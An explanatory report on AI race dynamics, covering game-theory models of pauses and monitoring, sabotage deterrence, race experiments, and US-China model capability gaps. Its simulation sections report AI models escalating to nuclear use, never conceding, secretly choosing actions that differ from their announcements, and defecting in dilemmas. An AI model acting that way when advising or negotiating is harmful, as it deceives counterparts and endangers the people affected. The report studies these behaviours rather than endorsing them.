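Removing the prize effect alone closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the hazard effect is removed first, removing the prize effect closes only 39% of it, because each effect strengthens the other. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, these shares fall to 69% and 20%.

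The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their compute into research, then made the prize effect strong enough to produce that choice. The model therefore shows how strong commercial prizes would have to be to explain the assumed speed, but it can't show that they cause fast development. The 69 months are a calculated result, but they depend on leaving customers' needs and companies' ordinary revenue out of the payoffs. A real industry would be unlikely to accept a rule that left 0.06% of its compute for improving its products.

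The result on openness depends less on particular numbers. If every company published its capability findings immediately, all would slow to the pace of the common rule. No company could get ahead, so there would be no prize for speed. Each company's research would also advance everyone's AI, so the company would face all the danger it added. Real companies are less open than this because they publish late and keep some work private. The model also leaves out the fact that foreign rivals can read the findings.

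Restraint by one company has much less effect. If only one of the three slows to the common rule's pace, the others cut their research only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. In this model, a promise of better safety checks that doesn't limit speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, doesn't slow the race either.

### How long could two countries keep a pause?

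A common rule for American companies would not bind Chinese ones. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) therefore models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, the spread of ideas from the leader. At first, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because there is less and less to copy as the gap closes. In a simplified version with constant research speed, catching up takes

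**T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ**

where G is the gap, δ (delta) is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. If diffusion is four times as fast as own research when the leader stops, T is almost exactly twice the original lag. The six and 12 months are again assumptions from the AI Futures Project, and Gan worked out the importance of diffusion from them.

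Now suppose both countries agree to pause capability research for 36 months while safety research continues. Each gets one of four payoffs:

- 2.5 if both keep the agreement
- 3.2 if it secretly advances and its rival doesn't respond in time
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it keeps pausing while its rival advances

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs monitoring. If a country catches its rival cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get a payoff of 1.0, the same as in a race. The threat to restart is believable because the honest country would get only 0.6 if it waited.

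Cheating then yields 3.2 if it goes undetected and 1.0 if it is caught in time, meaning before the follower has caught up with the frozen leader. It stops being attractive when the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. At the start, inspectors have a *response window* of 12 months. A 32% chance over 12 months requires 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months on average.

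Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times that monthly rate, or 0.86. Cooperation is then worth 2.5 − 0.86 = 1.64, more than the 1.0 from racing. Each country would accept a reduction of up to 1.5, the whole gain from cooperating.

Data centres keep growing during the pause. In the model, compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more chips and catches up faster, even though the visible gap in capability has not changed. Inspectors then have to work faster to reach the same 32%, which costs more.

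| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperating after that cost | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for it.

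At half the monitoring cost, a window of 3.4 months is enough, and cooperation lasts to month 31.8. The game stops applying then because too little of the 36-month pause is left for a country that cheated to catch up before it ends, not because the agreement collapses. At double the cost, the countries never agree at all. If restarting takes two months, the original limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9. A verified promise by both countries to do equal safety research extends the limit to about month 25.5 by making cooperation safer and so more valuable.

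Agreements are harder to reach when the countries are closely matched. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and relies on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no agreement is possible at the original cost of monitoring. Close rivals would need cheap, fast inspections from the first day of an agreement.

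There are good reasons not to take the dates literally. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Even when monitoring is just strong enough to deter a rational cheat, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time, which would reassure few governments. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, although in Gan's simulation the leader restarts after 36 months and still finishes the takeoff first.

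The payoffs also assume a 10% risk of catastrophe under cooperation and 40% in a race, while the simulation gives 2.3% and 80%. With the simulated figures, a country that catches its rival cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join a race that dangerous, so its threat to restart is not credible. Under these figures, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In the milder scenario, which starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, cooperation brings so little benefit that the agreement lasts about three days.

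### Limits at home while a rival races

A country that can't get an agreement may still restrain its own companies, but in Gan's model some limits raise the risk for the world. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe from either one is 80%. If the leader caps monthly risk, its companies must slow down whenever the risk gets too high. This lowers the risk from the leader's AI, considered alone, from 75% to 65%. But with the follower still racing, the global risk rises from 80% to 97%.

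The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when models are most dangerous. This gives the follower time to nearly catch up, so two highly capable and dangerous programmes run side by side for longer. Requiring researchers to use older AI models in their work has a similar effect and raises the global risk to 87%.

Limits reduce the global risk more when they take effect earlier, and their timing matters more here than how strict they look. A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, cuts that risk to 29%.

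But all of these figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, the 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, and a joint pause of 24 months leaves a risk of 79% instead of 7%. A government can use the model to see which guesses matter most, and here what happens after one country finishes matters more than the exact length of the pause. It can't use the percentages to judge how likely a catastrophe is, because the model's inputs already include a guess at that.

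### Can inspectors find a secret programme?

In Gan's model, inspectors detect cheating at whatever rate the countries pay for. In practice, whether countries can buy a given detection rate depends on what the inspectors are looking for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures, some of which are not ready for use. The measures include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, short-notice inspections and AI tools that review a company's code.

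Large training runs are much easier to detect than small experiments because they need big data centres. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight advanced Nvidia chips to develop. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so a secret programme would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

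It would also need researchers. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people could help advance the frontier, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch the most important ones. Watching them will become less useful as AI systems take over the research, since a government can copy those systems without hiring anyone.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that delay could make verified restraint impossible. Estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 after four years, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. Once a dangerous model exists, a country also can't easily prove that it has deleted every copy.

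Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and build on a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, so they have thought more about stopping AI than about the downsides of stopping. But their technical point also applies to milder agreements. Gan's clock advances as compute grows, and better algorithms would speed it up. Barnett's near-term recommendation, to keep chips where governments can find them, is fairly modest. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and very few factories make the best chips.

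### Threats of sabotage

In Gan's model, a country that discovers cheating can only restart its own programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a more forceful response, the threat of sabotage, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. The sabotage would start with covert interference in training runs and could escalate to physical attacks on data centres. A state would have a motive to sabotage its rival whether it expected the rival to succeed or to lose control of its AI.

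"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, already describes the position of the AI powers, because data centres are relatively easy to damage. To keep MAIM stable, the paper recommends that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to avoid attacking by mistake. The idea of preventive attack has a precedent in the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

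If the threat of sabotage worked, it would avoid some weaknesses of the agreements above. It doesn't require trust, and sabotage could set back a rival that had already pulled ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising because each side slows the other down instead of speeding itself up as it would in a race.

However, deterrence needs a threshold that both sides can recognize, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises doubts about whether AI has one. Training a commercial chatbot may look much like training a superintelligence. The attacker must also have the means of attack ready and be willing to use them, and governments may be too slow to develop them.

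For the threat of sabotage to remain credible, projects must also be vulnerable to foreign spies and saboteurs, yet secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model. Companies and governments have strong reasons to fix those vulnerabilities. If they succeed, covert sabotage will stop working, leaving only open attacks. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a peace that depended on threats to fire missiles at data centres would be dangerously unstable.

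## Race experiments with people and with AI models

A threat to attack data centres works only if the people threatened react as expected. Most of the mathematical models above assume that competitors always work out what is best for them and then do it, but real people often don't. Researchers have therefore put people, and more recently AI models, into small artificial contests to see what they do.

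### An online race between strangers

The most direct test is probably a game that Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) describe in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant ran an imaginary company and raced against one other participant. In every round, both chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so participants didn't know when it would end.

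The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Unsafe choices also paid slightly more in each round, but they exposed the winner to a setback that could wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

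The rules imply these average earnings, in points per player, for a race of nine rounds:

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher risk levels, two players do much better if both always choose Safe than if both always choose Unsafe. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once while the other stays Safe breaks the tie and wins the whole prize, leaving the rival with about 9 points. Each player is therefore tempted to choose Unsafe once, and the other is tempted to match it.

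Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's willingness to take risks to influence their choices. They measured this willingness by having participants pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

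Both predictions failed. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, although the screen showed them their own risk in every round. Their choice of gamble didn't predict how they raced either.

In the 10% group, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the first results, and its difference from the other two is only modestly significant. The groups also differed in makeup, with participants from South Africa accounting for 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. This comparison is therefore weak evidence that people take more risks when the risk is very low, although that may well be true.

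### What the participants responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 participants made after the first round. The clearest was that participants responded to their rival's last move. When a participant had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as if the rival had chosen Safe. This would raise a 45% chance to 60%.

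The paper takes its title from a weaker result. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step by which a participant trailed raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, enough to raise a 45% chance to 52%. The result is barely significant by the usual test (p = 0.048, so chance alone would produce an effect this large about one time in twenty), and it fails that test if the analysis leaves out what participants did in the first round. The estimated effect also nearly vanishes for participants who had just chosen Safe while their rival chose Unsafe, even though they had just lost ground. For those who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with trailing lowering the odds of another Unsafe choice.

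The rival's last move also appears to matter less in the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, where its effect narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). That regression accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so part of the apparent imitation may come from reckless pairs staying reckless.

Researchers who look at data in enough ways will find some patterns by chance, so these findings need a new experiment with predictions made in advance. Even if that experiment confirms them, they don't show that competition makes people reckless, because every participant had a rival. Measuring how much of the risk-taking came from the race would require a comparison group that developed the same technology alone.

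In the experiment, a setback also hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt the careful rival and everyone else too. People might be more careful with other people's lives than with their own £2, or less careful because others would share the damage. The experiment can't show which. It is mainly a reason to take imitation between governments seriously, since a government that sees a rival cut safety has a similar reason to follow, but the 56% figure doesn't measure how often governments would do so.

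### Races in which strategies spread by copying

The experiment builds on *evolutionary* models of AI races that Han and colleagues have published since 2020. In these models, each member of a population follows a fixed strategy, tends to copy strategies that earn more, and occasionally tries one at random. Players in the equilibrium models above instead calculate their best choice. Han and colleagues used such evolutionary models to study how regulation, rewards, penalties and voluntary commitments change the amount of unsafe development.

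Fernández Domingos and Han fitted a new version to their experiment with four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Start Safe, then copy the rival's last move.
- Start Unsafe, then copy the rival's last move.

If players reliably imitate whichever strategy earns more, Always Unsafe dominates when the maximum risk is 10%. At 60%, the most successful strategy is to start Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it is to start Safe and then copy the opponent. Many earlier models left out the strategy of starting Unsafe and then copying.

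However, the version that best fits the real choices is much noisier. In it, a player who compares strategies with someone earning 50 points more (half the prize) has only a 62% chance of switching to that person's strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han also picked the four strategies after seeing how people had behaved. The model shows that imitation could produce results like the experiment's, but people who often choose more or less at random would produce rather similar ones.

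### Experts playing governments and companies

Many players of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game, know more about AI or diplomacy than strangers playing for £2. Teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. The teams negotiate, divide their research effort and announce or hide policies, and a facilitator decides the results. The designers first described the game in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), after 30 events.

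*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2025) reviews 43 later games, played between September 2020 and July 2024. When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. Governments usually joined in by funding their own companies or buying from them. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and usually at least one party broke it.

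In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the winning team a chance to delay its most advanced AI because of safety concerns. No team accepted, although many players came from AI safety and had spent the game telling others how important safety was. Gruetzemacher et al. think that building trust over years and then agreeing on strict verification gives the best chance of a good outcome, because negotiations in the last turn usually failed.

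It is unclear how well these results predict real decisions. A player who deploys dangerous AI loses only a game, and the rules reward teams for reaching deployment. Players at the end of a long session may also be less willing to delay than a board of directors would be. Anthropic's postponement of a training run in November 2026 shows that a real company can choose to delay, though it did so before training rather than just before deployment.

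The facilitators also shape the outcome. Three people helped design the game, ran all 43 sessions and wrote up their impressions, and they acknowledge pushing the story in particular directions. They built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, which makes it unsurprising that governments usually fell behind. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That judgement may be sensible, but it was the moderator's rather than a Chinese government's.

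The records are also sparse, since the facilitators filled in their standard form after only 17 of the 43 games and their article mostly uses "often" or "usually" instead of counts. Players acting as China tended to take safety at least as seriously as those acting as the United States. But none of the games took place in China and most players were American or European, so this pattern shows how Westerners interested in AI risk imagine the Chinese government.

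RAND's games cover only what Americans would advise their own president to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it already and asks for government support. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

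This supports one step in the argument that rivalry leads to harm, since players who expected a bigger prize for speed also recommended more speed. But they may have held both opinions before the game. The scenario also presented China's racing as a fact, though this is the most disputed point outside the game. RAND influenced the results too, by having a simulated National Security Advisor lead each discussion and by giving players options that their imaginary staff had prepared. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine such scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. He says the games are meant for preparation rather than prediction, and they seem well suited to preparation. An official can learn something useful even from an unrealistic game, such as that nobody can check a company's claim to have built AGI.

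### AI models in one-off dilemmas

Researchers can run thousands of games with AI models cheaply and without bringing participants together. *GT-HarmBench* used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a database of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each with the structure of a standard game such as the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken. Fifteen models then each played against a copy of themselves. The two copies each chose once, without communicating, and succeeded if they reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff. They succeeded in 61% of the scenarios overall, with success rates of 77% in chicken, 57% in the stag hunt and 47% in the prisoner's dilemma.

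One of the prisoner's dilemmas concerns arms limitation. The model plays a defence minister whose country and main rival both have prototype drones that can kill without human approval. Each country gains by accelerating, but both would be better off if both accepted verifiable limits. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit. Across all 490 prisoner's dilemmas, Grok cooperated with a copy of itself 2% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 98% of the time.

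The wording of the games strongly affected the results. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models' success in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by almost 11 percentage points. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models chose the selfish option in the prisoner's dilemma about 91% of the time. A model that seems cooperative may therefore be responding to a story about weapons, and might give an official different advice if it received a table of payoffs instead.

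The researchers also tried to improve the results by changing the rules. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised success by 31 points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In the game of chicken, contracts raised the share of games ending in a crash from 6% to 38%, as models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight on. Non-binding messages raised that share to 26%.

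These results are a poor basis for predicting what a government will do, because a defence minister negotiates for months, answers to other people and lives with the consequences, whereas the model answers one question. They apply more directly to a government that asks a model for advice, or to AI systems that negotiate with each other. Even in those cases the scores may be too high, because the models played against copies of themselves, and a copy tends to make the same choice. When different models played each other, success fell by 6 points on average, and most of the drop was among the cooperative models.

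### AI models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three American models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all, which allowed for bluffing, revenge and ruined reputations in a way that a single choice does not. In every turn, each model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

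Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned GPT-5.2's already extreme actions into it. No model ever made a concession, however small, even when losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position. In one game, Claude recognised that both sides were in a dangerous spiral but escalated anyway, reasoning that otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve".

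Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. In games without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Some people fear that a country may similarly attack when its rival is about to reach superintelligence. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

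Human leaders have made concessions of a kind that no model made in 21 games, as when Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962. Payne also cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models may have treated the crisis as a game to win, with no real lives at stake. So Payne's simulation is better evidence of the danger of relying on such models for advice in a crisis than of how leaders would act without them. Newer models may behave differently.

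### Does a model's country of origin matter?

Payne's study can't answer this, because all three of its models are American. *GT-HarmBench* includes three Chinese models, one from DeepSeek and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, but its researchers compare developers and not countries. Simple averages of their results look like this:

| Developer | Models tested | Both sides cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | Best joint outcome in all games |
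|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2 | 87% | 83% |
| Meta (US) | 2 | 81% | 77% |
| OpenAI (US) | 5 | 59% | 66% |
| Google (US) | 2 | 14% | 55% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 1 | 8% | 46% |
| Alibaba (China) | 2 | 20% | 41% |
| xAI (US) | 1 | 2% | 35% |

Across all games, the 12 American models average 66% and the three Chinese models 42%, a gap of 24 points. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is twice as large, at 48 points, and the least cooperative developer is American. Three models from two companies are far too few to represent China, especially as both Qwen models are small. Differences in political leanings between Chinese and American models are a separate question.

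Even the differences between developers may not be stable. Anthropic's models were the most cooperative in *GT-HarmBench*, but in Payne's crises Claude used nuclear weapons in the largest share of games. The two studies tested different versions of Claude, so a change in training could explain some of the difference. The tasks are also very different. Payne's is a long crisis with an opponent who bluffs, while *GT-HarmBench* asks for a single choice in a short story, so a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

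The evidence about people is no better. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant effect of nationality, but they could compare only South Africans and Poles with everyone else.

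## How far apart American and Chinese models are

In several of the race models above, the danger depends on how close the competitors are. In Armstrong's model, a leader that knows a hostile rival is just behind can take almost no safety precautions without losing its lead. In Gan's model, two countries find it harder to keep to a pause when they are nearly level. So it matters whether Chinese AI models trail American ones by a few weeks or by most of a year. In 2026 well-informed people gave both estimates, partly because they relied on different tests and units.

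### Lags in months

A *capability lag* is the time a country's best model takes to reach a level that the leading country's best model has already reached. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculates it from an index that combines many tests. For each day, Epoch works out how much earlier an American model first surpassed that day's best Chinese model. From 2023 to late 2025, the top model was always American, and the lag averaged seven months. The lag never fell below four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4.

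Small changes in scores can shift the estimated lag by months, because the frontier moves in jumps. Epoch AI at first scored DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, at 144.6 and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, at 146.8. On those scores, China had not yet matched o3 and was seven and a half months behind. A later version of the index puts the two models at 146.5 and 147.3, a revision smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch's method counts the new scores as a tie. No American model clearly beat o3 until GPT-5 in August 2025, so the estimated lag on the same day in December shrinks to about four months.

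Epoch finds that in 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch compared open and closed models rather than countries, but nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and finds somewhat longer lags. In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June by Zhipu (now called Z.ai), was about level with GPT-5.2, a model six months older. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind.

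### What a gap in points means

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, based on which models solved which tasks, and puts both on a single scale. The distance between a model's ability and a task's difficulty gives the chance that the model will solve the task.

On this scale, 200 points triple the odds of success, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 3 to the power of 2.3, or about 12.5. (In July CAISI described the scale as 400 points for ten times the odds, which would make it 14.) How much the gap shows depends on how hard the task is:

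| Chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves the task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 5% | 40% |

The gap between the models depends on how hard the task is. A user who asks only easy questions would hardly notice a difference, but one model would be eight times as likely as the other to solve a very hard problem.

Percentage gaps are harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's 2.7% gap from March 2026 is a difference between Arena ratings, which the website calculates from its users' votes much as chess ratings are calculated from games. If the top ratings are around 1,500, the gap is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage gap depends on the rating scale's arbitrary zero point. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce it to 1.6% without changing any prediction about which model wins. The 56% preference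 rate is more useful, but it measures which answers people like, and on easy questions that is largely a matter of style.

### Hard tests, private tests and the developers' own tests

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern as the arithmetic above. These are some of the model's scores, in per cent, next to those of two American models. Anthropic had not released its Mythos Preview model to the public.

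| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
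| Building attacks on a web browser's code (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All three models score close to the maximum in the first two rows, so those tests can't distinguish them. The gap becomes large only further down the table.

CAISI built PortBench and has also kept its tasks private, so no developer can train on them, on purpose or by accident. With public tests, answers can leak into training data, and a developer can practise on similar problems until its model does better on the test than in ordinary use.

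Developers also choose which results to publish. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about two months behind the leading American models, but on CAISI's tests it was eight months behind. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 and no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

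Chinese developers probably tune their models to public tests to some extent, and American companies may too. But GLM-5.2 was far behind on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, which are both public, so the difficulty of the tests may explain as much of the gap as their secrecy does. Outsiders also can't check whether the tasks in private tests are fair.

Small choices by the tester also affect scores. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 special instructions from Zhipu for the mathematics tests. Without them, its scores were 5–10% lower, a larger difference than the gap between American and Chinese models reported in some of the year's headlines.

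### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, caused the biggest argument. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, just below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (60) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (59). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* quotes him as saying that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag.

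Other results from the same weeks don't fit that conclusion well. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 came first on a leaderboard where people vote on code for the visible part of websites, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some American models came close to 90%. Measured in odds, that gap is about as wide as the one CAISI had found between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

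Even Moonshot's own comparison did not show K3 in first place. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 35 tests that Moonshot had published. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, noted in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary, unofficial score for K3 on Epoch's index lay exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If that score is right, K3 performed as well as the trend would have predicted.

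K3 cost $0.94 per task, nearly as much as GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). People who say that Chinese models are both as good as American ones and far cheaper are sometimes combining the performance of one model with the price of another.

The most careful test of K3 covered only hacking. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran it jointly (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in the code that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24%. But K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

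The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models did so in six or seven. A model that is clearly behind can still be dangerous, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may not care much about the average.

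These results are preliminary. K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone, and the simulated network had no defenders. The American models also ran with some of their safeguards switched off. That is fair in a test of ability, but ordinary customers get less help with hacking from these models than the scores suggest. The security company Irregular tested K3 separately, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on self-contained tasks but no verified success on the hardest set.

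The gap in hacking may not be stable. UK AISI found that open-weight models had moved closer to closed ones during the year, according to a summary of its analysis in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the finding is UK AISI's.

### Where the 3% gap came from

In October 2026 newspapers reported an estimate by Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, that the American lead had shrunk to a record low of 3%. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Lea had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives 6% for June.

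Ifeng's *US lead over China in AI falls to 3%, a record low* (2026, in Chinese) bases the 3% on the difference between two scores on LiveBench, a public ranking. It reports that the best model, from Anthropic, scored 83.4, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

A LiveBench score has a real zero, so this percentage means more than one based on Arena ratings, but it still makes the gap look small. The same two scores imply that DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points than Anthropic's (18.9 versus 16.6). As the leader's score approaches 100, a follower's score will also tend to catch up, whatever happens on harder problems. Lea warned that such rankings change and that good scores may not earn Chinese companies any money.

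The gap on LiveBench fell from 15% to 3% in less than a year, which is still good evidence that Chinese models improved quickly at the kind of task the benchmark contains. It doesn't show how many months behind they are, because closing a 3% gap could take anywhere from a few weeks to most of a year.

### Testers with something at stake

CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls on China. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a NIST press release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Because the head of its department promotes American AI in this way, CAISI's findings need to be checked.

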